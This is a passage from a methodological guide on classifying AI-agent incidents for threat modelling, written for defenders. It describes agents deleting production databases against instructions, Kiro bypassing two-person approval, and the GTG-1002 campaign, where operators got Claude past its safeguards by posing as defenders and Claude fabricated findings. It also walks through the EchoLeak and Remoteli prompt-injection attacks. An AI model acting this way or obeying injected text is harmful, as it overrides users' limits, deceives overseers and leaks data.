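Their preferred method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software makes one embedding for a report and one for each incident, then ranks the incidents by how similar their embeddings are to the report's. Russo and colleagues trained the model on three-quarters of the data and tested it on 475 reports they had held back. They counted how often the correct incident came among the top three:

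| Method | Correct incident in top three |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% |
| Keyword search with added machine-written queries | 70.4% |
| Embeddings of titles only | 77.2% |
| Embeddings of titles and full text | 98.2% |

The best method failed on only about nine of the 475 reports. The gap between the last two rows suggests that comparing full descriptions, not just titles, would help when merging AIAAIC with the AI Incident Database.

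Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the 98.2% doesn't show how well the software can recognise new events or that it can take over the job. The software ranks existing incidents, so it would wrongly match a report about a new event to one of them. There were also nearly five reports per incident on average, so the model had probably trained on other reports about many of the incidents in the test.

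In another experiment, Russo and colleagues added the training reports in date order, in five batches. The top-three score was 92.1% after the first batch, dropped to 88.3% after the third, and reached 95.3% after the last. They describe the improvement as consistent, which seems overstated given the drop.

Reports of separate events can also use similar wording. Besides the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, the AI Incident Database has a case in which Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider. The software is likely to flag reports about all three as similar. It can supply a shortlist of possible duplicates, but a person should compare the date, the victim and the product before merging any reports.

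### Screening candidates

Wang and colleagues rejected systems that weren't agents and events without an actual failure or harm. They also excluded 68 of their 950 candidates because the problem, such as a dispute over training data, did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

These criteria suit a study of how people and agents interact, but copying them into a security project would discard useful evidence. They exclude research on systems that nobody has deployed, and failures that happen entirely among agents. A team modelling the payments agent might use these criteria instead:

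- Keep a case if a source describes something the system did, or tried to do, with money, accounts or payment records.
- Keep demonstrations and blocked attempts, but mark them separately from cases in which somebody lost money.
- Exclude a case if a person made the payment after reading the system's advice.
- Exclude a case if the sources call the system an agent but never describe what it did.

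The team should record why it excluded each case, so that someone who later wants to study misleading payment advice can retrieve those cases without repeating the search.

Criteria are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. To test this, two members of Wang's team independently screened 50 candidates, marking each as included or as excluded for one of the three reasons. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

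κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the two people agreed, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters because most candidates were relevant, so two people assigning the four labels at random, in the proportions found across all 950 candidates, would still agree about 56% of the time.

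The team's kappa was 0.85, which is high. If the 50 candidates had the same mix of labels as the full set, this corresponds to agreement on about 47 of them.

The two screeners discussed their disagreements and then divided the other 900 candidates between them, so only one person judged each of those cases. At the same rate of disagreement, about 60 of the 900 labels would have depended on which screener read the case, though some of those disagreements would have been only about the reason for exclusion. Having two people screen every case would be sensible for a smaller project. A practitioner working alone can ask a colleague to screen a sample without seeing the original decisions.

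### Measuring what the search missed

Screening cannot recover relevant records that the search missed. To check for such records, Wang and colleagues applied the same criteria to a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that none of their search routes had picked up. They found 23 relevant incidents, or 8.2% of the sample.

They did not turn this into an estimate of recall, the proportion of all relevant cases in the databases that a search finds. The following arithmetic is the present writer's and not theirs:

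missed cases ≈ 2,775 × 23 / 280 ≈ 228

recall ≈ 695 / (695 + 228) ≈ 75%

The search therefore found about three-quarters of the relevant cases. The sample was fairly small, so the 95% interval for the number of missed cases is wide, from roughly 154 to 334, which puts recall between about 68% and 82%. Recall may be slightly higher if some of the missed records describe incidents that the team had already found in the other database. The estimate applies to all cases under the team's broad definition of an agent, so recall for the more autonomous cases could be higher or lower.

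Missing a quarter of the cases matters less if they resemble the ones already found. All 23 missed cases in the sample fitted the twelve failure modes that Wang and colleagues had drawn from their corpus, but a sample that small can't rule out a rare new type. If 12% of all missed cases needed a new category, a sample of 23 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. That would be about 27 of the 228 missed cases, and one of them could be an unusual failure that is especially important to include in a threat model.

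The team kept nearly three of every four candidates they screened, but to find the rest they would have had to read about 12 of the remaining records for each further case. It would be more efficient to look at why the search missed the 23. If several involve the same product, or are described with a word such as "assistant" where the search used "agent", the practitioner can add that term, search again, and check a fresh random sample to see whether recall has improved.

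A sample with no relevant cases doesn't prove that the search found everything. If Wang and colleagues had found none in their 280, up to about 30 relevant records could plausibly have remained among the 2,775. Practitioners should report the sample size with the result so that readers can judge how thorough the check was.

### Using cases without a modern agent

Sometimes a thorough search finds few or no agent cases, especially for a new kind of product. Incidents involving older automated systems can fill part of the gap. People have long let software place orders, dispatch workers and steer vehicles, and some of the resulting failures could happen again with agents.

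To judge whether an older case is close enough, a practitioner can write it out as a sequence of steps and put the agent in place of the original system. The case is useful if it meets four conditions:

- The old system carried out the harmful step itself, and no person approved that step.
- The agent has a similar kind of authority, such as spending money or publishing text.
- The cause could also exist around the agent, for example a missing spending limit, a stop command that fails, or input from strangers.
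- A test or safeguard based on the old case would also make sense for the agent.

An incident-management bot at an Australian telecommunications company meets all four criteria for the payments agent. According to Wang and colleagues, the bot repeatedly sent technicians out by mistake and continued while staff tried to stop it, at substantial cost. The payments agent could likewise keep paying out the company's money while employees look for a way to stop it. The obvious test is to start a batch of payments, order the agent to stop, and count how many more go through.

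Most older cases are only partly comparable. The trading program in the table below is invented, and the other three cases are real:

| Older case | What could also happen with an agent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| A trading program repeats an order because no confirmation arrives | A payments agent repeats a transfer after a timeout | The program can only repeat its order, while an agent might look for another way to pay |
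| A Tesla on Autopilot drives under a lorry's trailer after its driver has largely stopped supervising | An employee stops checking an agent that has worked well for months | The car's failure to avoid the trailer says nothing about software that reads invoices |
| The Remoteli bot publishes text based on posts it monitors, with no human check | An agent acts on text from strangers before anyone reviews it | A bot that only posts text cannot show how an agent would choose among several tools |
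| Microsoft's Tay chatbot becomes abusive within 16 hours as it adapts to users | Harmful messages build up in an agent's memory and change its later conduct | An agent that keeps nothing between tasks doesn't have this weakness |

The Tesla case is useful because it supports the concern that people stop supervising automation that usually works. Wang and colleagues report that the driver had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his final trip, his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that it was engaged, despite 13 warnings. Similarly, an approval button would be a weak safeguard for the payments agent if the employee pressing it had seen a thousand correct payments in a row.

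Comparing conventional trading programs with language-model agents is most misleading when the threat is disobedience. A trading program that exceeds a sensible limit usually does so because nobody programmed the limit or because the code contains an error, whereas the Replit agent acted against plain-language instructions. Press reports might describe both systems as having "gone rogue", but only the Replit case is evidence about how an agent treats instructions. Trading failures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a language model ignores a limit in its prompt.

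Older cases can also distort totals. Of AIR's 44 records of physical systems without generative AI, 43 involved realised harm. Limiting the registry to generative systems lowers the share of records with realised harm from 38% to 32%. Practitioners should therefore mark these comparison cases in a separate column and exclude them from counts of agent incidents.

An incident involving the same product may not be a close match either. Atherton and McGregor warn that a system may change substantially while keeping its name, so a failure from 2022 may involve very different technology from the product sold in 2026. If the product has since gained the ability to run commands or spend money, its older failures need to meet the same four conditions as any other comparison.

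## Classifying harm, cause and intent

After selecting the cases, a practitioner classifies them to group similar ones. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* offers three sets of labels for this, and the contributors of each set are responsible for it. CSET's harm taxonomy and MIT's risk domains mainly describe what harm occurred, while the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy and MIT's causal taxonomy describe why it occurred. None of the sets is official. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the database works on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

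### What harm occurred

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed its taxonomy mainly to establish whether an AI system harmed anyone. Its definition of AI harm, given in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, has four required elements:

- an entity that experienced the harm
- a harm event, or a harm issue
- a direct link from the harm to a consequence of the system's behaviour
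- an AI system

Many incidents in the database lack at least one of these elements. For example, CSET's annotators coded 82 incidents in the information and communication sector, and only 59 met the definition.

CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) separates tangible harm, which is "observable, verifiable, and definitive", from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly or which has no material or physical effect. A payments agent that sends £40,000 to a stranger causes the company a tangible financial loss, while sending the stranger a supplier's private records causes intangible harm. CSET also distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may occur, so an annotator can record a transfer that a bank clerk stopped without counting it as a loss.

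MIT's domain taxonomy has seven categories: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Some of these describe the source of a danger but not the damage it did. "Malicious actors", for instance, could cover a stolen pension or a faked speech. Mylius (2025) acknowledged this gap in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, which describes the software behind the MIT tracker. He added severity ratings for ten types of harm based on CSET's taxonomy, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement.

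The domains are too broad for finding agents that disobey. In a July 2026 copy of the labels, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed 261 incidents under system safety, failures and limitations. Of these, 253 were in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness". That leaves at most eight for "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which seems the natural place for an agent that ignores its instructions. The Replit deletion could fit either subdomain, since the agent acted against its user's wishes and also failed to work reliably, so a search for similar cases should cover both.

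### Why it happened

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) links what an AI system was for, what technology it used, and what technical failure led to the harm. News reports rarely explain the technology, so the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page provides two levels of confidence, "known" for labels that are almost certainly right and "potential" for labels that are probably right. Annotators attach the passage that supports each label and can explain their reasoning.

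Suppose a payments agent overpays a supplier's invoice. If the company's investigation found that the agent had never handled invoices in that format, "Generalization Failure" could be labeled a known cause. If an outside engineer only suspects this from a news article, it should be labeled a potential cause. A threat modeler would build a safeguard around a known cause but investigate a potential one first.

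GMF's labels mostly describe an older generation of AI. The most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24), while code generation appears once, as a potential goal. GMF also classifies technical failures, which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* acknowledges is a poor fit for malicious use, because a system can work as designed and still help someone do harm.

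MIT's causal taxonomy is simpler and covers more incidents. Each one gets a label for entity, intent and timing:

| Field | What it records | Incidents in the July 2026 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The main cause of the risk | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was expected from pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | The stage at which the risk occurred | Post-deployment 958, pre-deployment 22, other 8 |

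The intent field is easy to misread because its definition doesn't specify whose goal matters. Only 289 incidents have an entity other than AI, so at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must name AI as the main cause:

416 − (281 + 8) = 127

This does not mean that 127 AI systems meant to do harm, since MIT's example of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody programmed to deceive. CSET's earlier taxonomy was clearer on this point. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines an incident as "deliberate or expected" if the system acted roughly as at least one person or organisation responsible for it expected.

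### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

These labels work reasonably well when one party causes the harm, but less well when people choose the aim and an agent does most of the work, as reportedly happened in incident 1263.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

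The group's operators chose the targets. They persuaded Claude to take part by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and claiming that the work was defensive testing. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to the group. The operators approved the move from scanning to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work.

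Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 incident. This share of the activity doesn't measure responsibility, because choosing a target can take seconds but determines what follows. The estimate also comes from the company that sells Claude, including for cyber defence. The AI Incident Database's page on the incident lists 34 reports, but its summary attributes the discovery to Anthropic, so the number of reports adds little independent support.

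The table below applies each taxonomy's definitions to the campaign. It is an illustration and does not reproduce labels from the database.

| Taxonomy | Best-fitting label | What the label hides |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm | Intangible harm that occurred, for the confirmed intrusions | The targets with no confirmed intrusion |
| MIT domain | Malicious actors: cyberattacks | How the operators got past Claude's safety training |
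| GMF failure | No clear fit; perhaps "Generalization Failure", as a potential cause | That the agent mostly did what its operators wanted |
| MIT entity | Human | The agent's share of the work |
| MIT intent | Intentional | That the operators told Claude it was doing defensive testing |
| MIT timing | Post-deployment | Little |

The entity label is the biggest problem. MIT's definition puts "improper use of AI systems" under human causes, so "human" is the natural choice. The campaign then gets the same three causal labels as a fraudster who asks a chatbot to draft one email and sends it himself. Choosing "AI" would record the agent's role, but would make the campaign look like the Replit deletion, where no attacker was involved. "Other" is available for ambiguous cases, but would give a reader almost no information.

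CSET's autonomy field requires a similar choice. It has separate levels for systems that work with no simultaneous oversight, systems that a person watches and can override, and systems that only suggest actions for a person to approve. Claude scanned networks largely unsupervised but waited for approval before attacking, so no single level describes the whole campaign.

GMF is hard to apply to this attack because the technical failure that Anthropic documents most clearly made the attack less effective. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. An annotator would be wrong to list this failure as a cause of the harm, but a defender would want to know about it because a more accurate model might have done more damage.

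A practitioner can keep the general labels for searching and add separate fields for who set the aim, who carried out each step and who approved it. The campaign would then appear both in searches for malicious use and in searches for agents that break into networks.

### Where people disagree

Even careful people classify the same incident differently. Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed their work. *Lessons for Editors* reports that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task. Intangible harm was especially difficult to classify because annotators often could not tell whether it had happened or only might have.

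The editors also describe problems that training would not fix. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families claiming childcare benefits. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and the harm continued long afterwards because some children went into foster care. Other incidents harm society without an identifiable victim. For example, YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result (incident 348).

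Missing facts are probably the biggest difficulty in classifying incidents that involve agents. Some facts are private, such as those in a company's logs, and others were never recorded or have been destroyed. Even with good logs, an annotator cannot be sure what would have happened without the AI system. For example, GTG-1002 might have broken into some of the same organisations using human hackers, only more slowly. In long incidents, the developer may also update the model partway through, and the annotator then has to work out which version failed.

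Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the taxonomies covers the whole database. In 2024, *Lessons for Editors* reported that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. MIT's labels covered 988 of the roughly 1,500 incidents in the July 2026 copy. MIT's separate tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?* As with tags, filtering by any of these labels excludes every unlabelled record.

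The percentages also depend on which copy of the tracker is used. In the database's copy, 42% of incidents are intentional and 29% involve malicious actors. In an earlier version of the tracker, described in MIT's *Risk Classification Overview*, the figures were 51% and 35%. Newer incidents may explain much of the difference, since 57% of those from 2025 involved malicious actors.

### How well language models classify incidents

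Mylius's 2025 version of the tracker's software made two requests to Claude Sonnet for each incident. In the first, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and chose the domain and causal labels. In the second, it rated severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. Any harm missed in the first step therefore could not be rated in the second. The software also stores a short reason for every label, so users can check doubtful ones.

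Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. MIT compared eight language models with that consensus, using the reviewers' initial agreement with each other as the baseline.

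For ordered ratings such as severity, MIT used a weighted version of kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one rater chose i while the other chose j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often chance alone would produce that pair. Squaring the gap between the two ratings gives large disagreements more weight, so a disagreement of 1 versus 4 counts nine times as much as 1 versus 2.

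The two reviewers' agreement scored only 0.31 on severity, which is "fair" on the usual scale, and 0.56 on risk level under the EU AI Act, which is "moderate". Several models matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on severity, domain and cause with their original instructions. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models scored below zero, so they agreed with the consensus less often than expected by chance. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human standard on all five taxonomies.

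This is encouraging but weak evidence. MIT tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them, though it plans to hold back a separate set in future. With only ten incidents, one changed label moves the agreement on domains by ten percentage points. The comparison probably also favours the models, because a consensus removes some of each reviewer's mistakes, which makes it easier to agree with than another individual. Matching human agreement on severity is also a low standard, since the humans scored only 0.31.

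The good results on cause need particular caution because MIT measured them by the percentage of exact matches, without correcting for chance. Timing is one of the three causal labels, and a program that always answered "post-deployment" would match 97% of the existing timing labels in the database's copy.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a similar check using Claude 3.5 Haiku. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a human, compared with 0.56 between two humans. For chatbot incidents, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The study treats this as a sanity check because each topic had only a few pairs of raters, and one perfect score may have resulted from a rater seeing the model's labels.

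The type of source also affects how reliably incidents can be classified. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to classify 6,639 incidents and treated their agreement as a sign of confidence. It warns that its counts are less reliable for the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which read like journalism, than for the 6,297 from security databases. Most agent failures without an attacker reach the public through the press, so counts of them are probably less reliable too.

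A practitioner can use a similar method on a small scale by running two or three different models and reading every case where they disagree. Some of the cases where they agree are also worth checking, since different models can make the same mistake.

### Events during training and testing

The pre-deployment category, which holds about 2% of the tracker's incidents, does not reliably identify incidents that occur during training and testing. MIT treats a product as deployed once end users, and not only its developers, are using it, so the label depends on the product's status and can miss what was happening at the time. In the Claude evaluations described earlier, an internal research model that compromised a real company would count as pre-deployment, but a model already on sale that did the same thing in the same kind of test could count as post-deployment.

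It is also unclear whether the label refers to the cause or the harm. MIT's June update describes the causal taxonomy as recording the stage that the harm "stems from". By that definition, a hiring system that discriminates because of its training data should be labelled pre-deployment. Yet the database's copy has 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, and only 22 pre-deployment incidents of any kind. The model probably labels incidents by the stage at which people were harmed.

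CSET's approach suits agents better. Its annotators answer separate questions about whether the system was on sale or in use, whether the event was a test, whether developers or users ran the test, and whether conditions were controlled or operational. Suppose developers trying out an unreleased payments agent connect it to a live bank account by mistake, and it pays a stranger £40,000. MIT's label would group this with coding errors that never left the laboratory. The answers to CSET's questions would show that a developer's test took place in operational conditions, so an obvious safeguard would be to check what a test agent can reach before starting it.

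The database's copy has only 22 pre-deployment incidents, so a practitioner can read them all. Searching the post-deployment incidents for words such as "evaluation", "pilot", "sandbox" and "red team" should find tests of products already on sale.

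## Recording what the agent did and what it was allowed to do

To turn a case into a test, a tester needs to know the harm and its general cause, but also the details of the agent's action. Someone testing a payments agent against an old incident, for example, needs to know what triggered the harmful action, what the agent had permission to do, and whether there were any safeguards against it. Recording these details on the same coding form for every case makes cases from different databases comparable.

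The form below mostly follows AIR's fields, with plainer names. It also has fields for approval points and whether anyone could undo the result, two details that Wang and colleagues found missing from both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database.

| Field | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | What part did the AI system play? | The agent acted; the AI was the target; a person acted on its output; someone only elicited output |
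| Disclosure class | How did the event become public? | Seen in the wild; reported by a vulnerability finder; shown in research; no-adversary failure |
| Outcome | Did a real party suffer a consequence? | Realised; demonstrated |
| Autonomy level | How independently did the system act in this event? | Assistant; approval-gated copilot; semi-autonomous; fully autonomous |
| Attack surface | What kind of system or component was involved? | One or more of twelve types |
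| Trigger | What set off the harmful action? | One of eight families, plus the source's own wording |
| Tools and permissions | What could the agent do, and what had someone allowed it to do? | Free text |
| Guardrail | Which controls or approval points existed, and did they hold? | Type of control; held, failed or bypassed; none |
| Consequence | What happened, to whom, and could anyone undo it? | Free text |

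Every field also accepts "unknown". Coders should copy the sentence that supports each answer, so that a colleague can check one field without rereading all the sources. Enkrypt AI lets visitors filter AIR by disclosure class, attack surface, autonomy and realised harm, so coders can use its labels as a starting point for those fields.

### Who acted and whether anyone suffered

The four causal roles call for different safeguards. If a payments agent sends £40,000 to a stranger, the agent acted. If thieves copy the bank password from the agent's server, the agent was the target. If the agent gives a clerk the wrong account number and the clerk pays, a person acted on its output. If a researcher gets the agent to write a fake invoice that nobody uses, the researcher only elicited output. A spending limit on the agent would help in the first case but would not stop the thieves or the clerk.

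Disclosure class and outcome often go together, but a coder who infers one from the other will make mistakes. Kumar and colleagues list five cases that came from research or vulnerability reports and still involved realised harm. In one of them (AIR-2026-0018), attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. In another (AIR-2025-0010), Copilot returned private code and working credentials from its cache. Conversely, 18 of the 110 attacks or attempts seen in the wild involved no realised harm.

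### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. Aim Labs, a security research team, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, follows the instructions, and puts confidential details into its reply. The employee's software automatically sends those details to the attacker when it displays the reply.

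Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) call this a "real-world" exploit in the full title of *EchoLeak*. Kumar and colleagues cite the paper but code the case as demonstrated, because nobody documented harm to a customer. "Real-world" fairly describes the product, which many businesses were using, but the outcome field records harm to victims. Reddy and Gujral themselves conclude that private disclosure prevented harm. In GCVE's public entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact "total" and exploitation "none". A coder who relied on the title or the impact rating would probably have chosen the wrong outcome.

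An attack labeled "demonstrated" may still have had victims. Aim Labs wrote the attack so that the employee would see no sign of a leak, and a real victim might never have complained. If a court filing later identifies a victim, the coder should change the label.

Kumar and colleagues give EchoLeak their lowest autonomy level, "assistant", although it was a "zero-click" attack that worked "without relying on specific user behavior", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Zero-click means that the victim did not have to click anything in the malicious email. The victim still had to ask Copilot for something, and Copilot had no continuing task of its own. Autonomy concerns how much the system did between points of human involvement, not how little help the attacker needed from the victim.

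### The Remoteli bot

The Remoteli bot was a much simpler system with the highest autonomy level. Remoteli.io, a remote jobs website, ran the bot on Twitter using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, the bot automatically replied to any mention of "remote work". On 15 September 2022, Twitter users discovered that they could control it by putting instructions in their posts.

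Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) describes users making the bot repeat embarrassing and ridiculous phrases. In Willison's favourite example, it posted that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". Kumar and colleagues classify the bot as fully autonomous because it ran continuously and chose what to publish from posts it monitored, without a person approving anything.

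The table below shows the completed form for both cases. Kumar and colleagues explain the two autonomy labels and EchoLeak's outcome in their paper. The other answers come from applying their definitions to the published accounts.

| Field | EchoLeak | Remoteli bot |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Agent acted | Agent acted |
| Disclosure class | Reported by a vulnerability finder | Seen in the wild |
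| Outcome | Demonstrated | Realised, if public embarrassment counts |
| Autonomy level | Assistant | Fully autonomous |
| Attack surface | Enterprise assistant | Other |
| Trigger | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection through public posts |
| Tools and permissions | Could read the employee's emails and files | Could read and publish posts |
| Guardrail | Filters on inputs, links and outside content; all bypassed | No human approval; any filters unknown |
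| Consequence | No documented victim | Embarrassing posts from a company account |

The less autonomous system could have done far more damage, so the autonomy level should not serve as a severity rating. It is more useful for choosing a safeguard. Requiring a person to approve each post would probably have stopped the Remoteli pranks. Requiring the employee to approve Copilot's answer would have done little, because the employee had asked for an answer and could not see what was wrong with it.

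### The levels in between

AIR has two intermediate autonomy levels. An approval-gated copilot must get explicit confirmation before taking a consequential action. A semi-autonomous agent takes several such actions without separate approval, but within a task that a user gave it. Replit's agent did this when it deleted the database.

Coders choose the highest level of independence shown in the event, regardless of the product's advertising. Under this rule, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would probably count as semi-autonomous. The coder should record the operators' approvals separately, under "guardrail".

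Only 25 of the 336 AIR records in which a generative AI system acted involve approval-gated copilots. The others involve 83 assistants, 169 semi-autonomous systems and 59 fully autonomous ones. A team whose payments agent asks for confirmation will find few close precedents and may have to adapt cases from the neighbouring levels.

Autonomy labels from different projects are not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues use only two bands, and an agent whose user approves its proposals falls into the high one. In AIR, the same arrangement is one level above the lowest. Wang and colleagues' low band also includes an Amazon Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was away. Someone applying AIR's definitions might well choose a higher level for that incident, because nobody was involved when it happened. Anyone combining the two datasets should recode autonomy from the original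 sources.

### Triggers, permissions and guardrails

AIR's attack surface field has twelve categories: enterprise assistants, coding agents, browser agents, agents that operate a whole computer, servers that connect agents to tools, agent frameworks, plug-ins, multi-agent systems, memory stores, consumer chatbots, autonomous operations, and "other". The field's name is slightly misleading, because it also applies to incidents that involve no attack.

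The eight trigger families are:

- indirect prompt injection
- direct prompt injection, in which the attacker addresses the system directly
- a malicious component, such as a compromised plug-in
- a conventional software vulnerability
- misuse
- the physical environment
- autonomous action with no adversary
- other

Nearly a quarter of AIR's records (113 of 487) are in the "Other" family. Coders should therefore write down the trigger in the source's words before choosing a family, as AIR does, because several odd cases may later prove to have something in common. The trigger also needs a separate field from disclosure class. If a self-driving car hits a lorry with no attacker involved, the disclosure class would be no-adversary failure and the trigger would be the physical environment.

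The tools and permissions field should cover what the task required, what the agent's credentials allowed, and what the user had told it to do. These were badly mismatched in the PocketOS deletion. According to Wang and colleagues, the Cursor agent used an access token issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to destroy production data. Recording only that "the agent had database access" would be accurate but would leave out this mismatch, which is the mistake most worth testing for.

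An entry for a guardrail that failed also needs to say how it failed. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. The agent could therefore bypass the two-person approval that production changes normally need, and it took an AWS cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Recording the guardrail as "two-person approval, bypassed through inherited access" gives a tester a specific weakness to try. "Two-person approval" alone would suggest that the control was working, and "none" would suggest that Amazon had never set one up.

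Coders should also distinguish instructions from enforced controls, because an agent can ignore a prompt telling it not to delete anything, but it can't delete anything through an account that lacks delete permission.

### When the sources do not answer

Public sources often lack the information needed to fill in these fields. Enkrypt AI lists guardrail presence and outcome among the details coded for every AIR record, but for 390 of the 487 records (80%), Kumar and colleagues found no information on whether controls worked. The agent's tool privileges are unknown in all 487. Information is also too sparse to analyse the agent's authority, whether its actions were reversible, or the size of financial losses.

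The right code for all of these is "unknown". A reporter writing about a deleted database may never ask which permission checks the company used, and the company may prefer not to discuss them. "None" is appropriate only when a source supports it. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm's agent that exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request, with no approval checkpoint between the request and the export.

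Treating silence as absence would produce a striking but false result. AIR would appear to show that at least 80% of its cases had no working control, and a reader might conclude that installing one prevents most incidents. The data cannot support any such figure. If k is the number of records in which a control is known to have failed, the true share of records with a failed control lies between

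k / 487 and (k + 390) / 487

If k were 60, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 92%. The range is 80 percentage points wide for any k because 80% of the records have no information. Kumar and colleagues therefore exclude control outcomes from their statistics and use the descriptions only to find and compare cases.

A team can still use details missing from an incident record to design tests. For example, if nobody knows whether the agent in an old case had a spending limit, the team can run its own payments agent with and without one.

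Better information may eventually come from companies. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed a framework that would require participating companies to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records. These records would help investigators even if the companies never published them, but would fill gaps in public databases only if the companies released the relevant details.

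### Finding the cause

The form describes what happened, but explaining why it happened takes a separate analysis. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from the study of human error in fields such as aviation to divide the causes of agent incidents into three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors come from the particular task and surroundings. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task, and they arise from system and contextual factors.

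Suppose a payments agent pays the same invoice twice. At least six explanations are possible:

| Type | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| System factor | The software around the model discarded the bank's confirmation |
| Contextual factor | The bank's service was faulty and sent no confirmation |
| Cognitive error: observation | The agent overlooked the confirmation |
| Cognitive error: understanding | It read "pending" as "failed" |
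| Cognitive error: decision-making | It chose to pay again without considering a check of the account |
| Cognitive error: action | It wrote the payment request incorrectly, and the bank processed it twice |

A news article saying that "the agent paid twice" is consistent with all six. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for flaws in an agent's outputs and behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

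To tell the explanations apart, an investigator needs three kinds of information: activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools.

| Type of cause | Evidence needed | What the public can usually find |
|---|---|---|
| System factors: training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | Those instructions, change logs, technical documents, logs from each component | Little, unless the developer explains the failure |
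| Contextual factors: the task, the tools, the information available | The user's request, the pages or emails the agent read, tool versions, permissions and error messages | The task and perhaps the malicious content, but seldom the exact permissions |
| Cognitive errors: observation, understanding, decision-making, action | The model's written reasoning, together with its outputs and actions in order | The final action, and rarely the reasoning |

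Contextual factors are therefore the easiest to establish from public records. Some tools have public manuals, and a user can often say what the task was. System factors usually become known only when a company discloses them. In May 2025, for example, xAI attributed its Grok chatbot's unprompted remarks about alleged "white genocide" in South Africa to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. Even a company with full access to its system may be unable to confirm the cause. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that a combination of training changes "may have played a part".

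Cognitive errors are the hardest to establish from outside. EchoLeak is one of the best-documented agent vulnerabilities, yet Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. A mistake would suggest separating outside content from trusted requests more clearly, while knowing compliance would suggest training the model to refuse.

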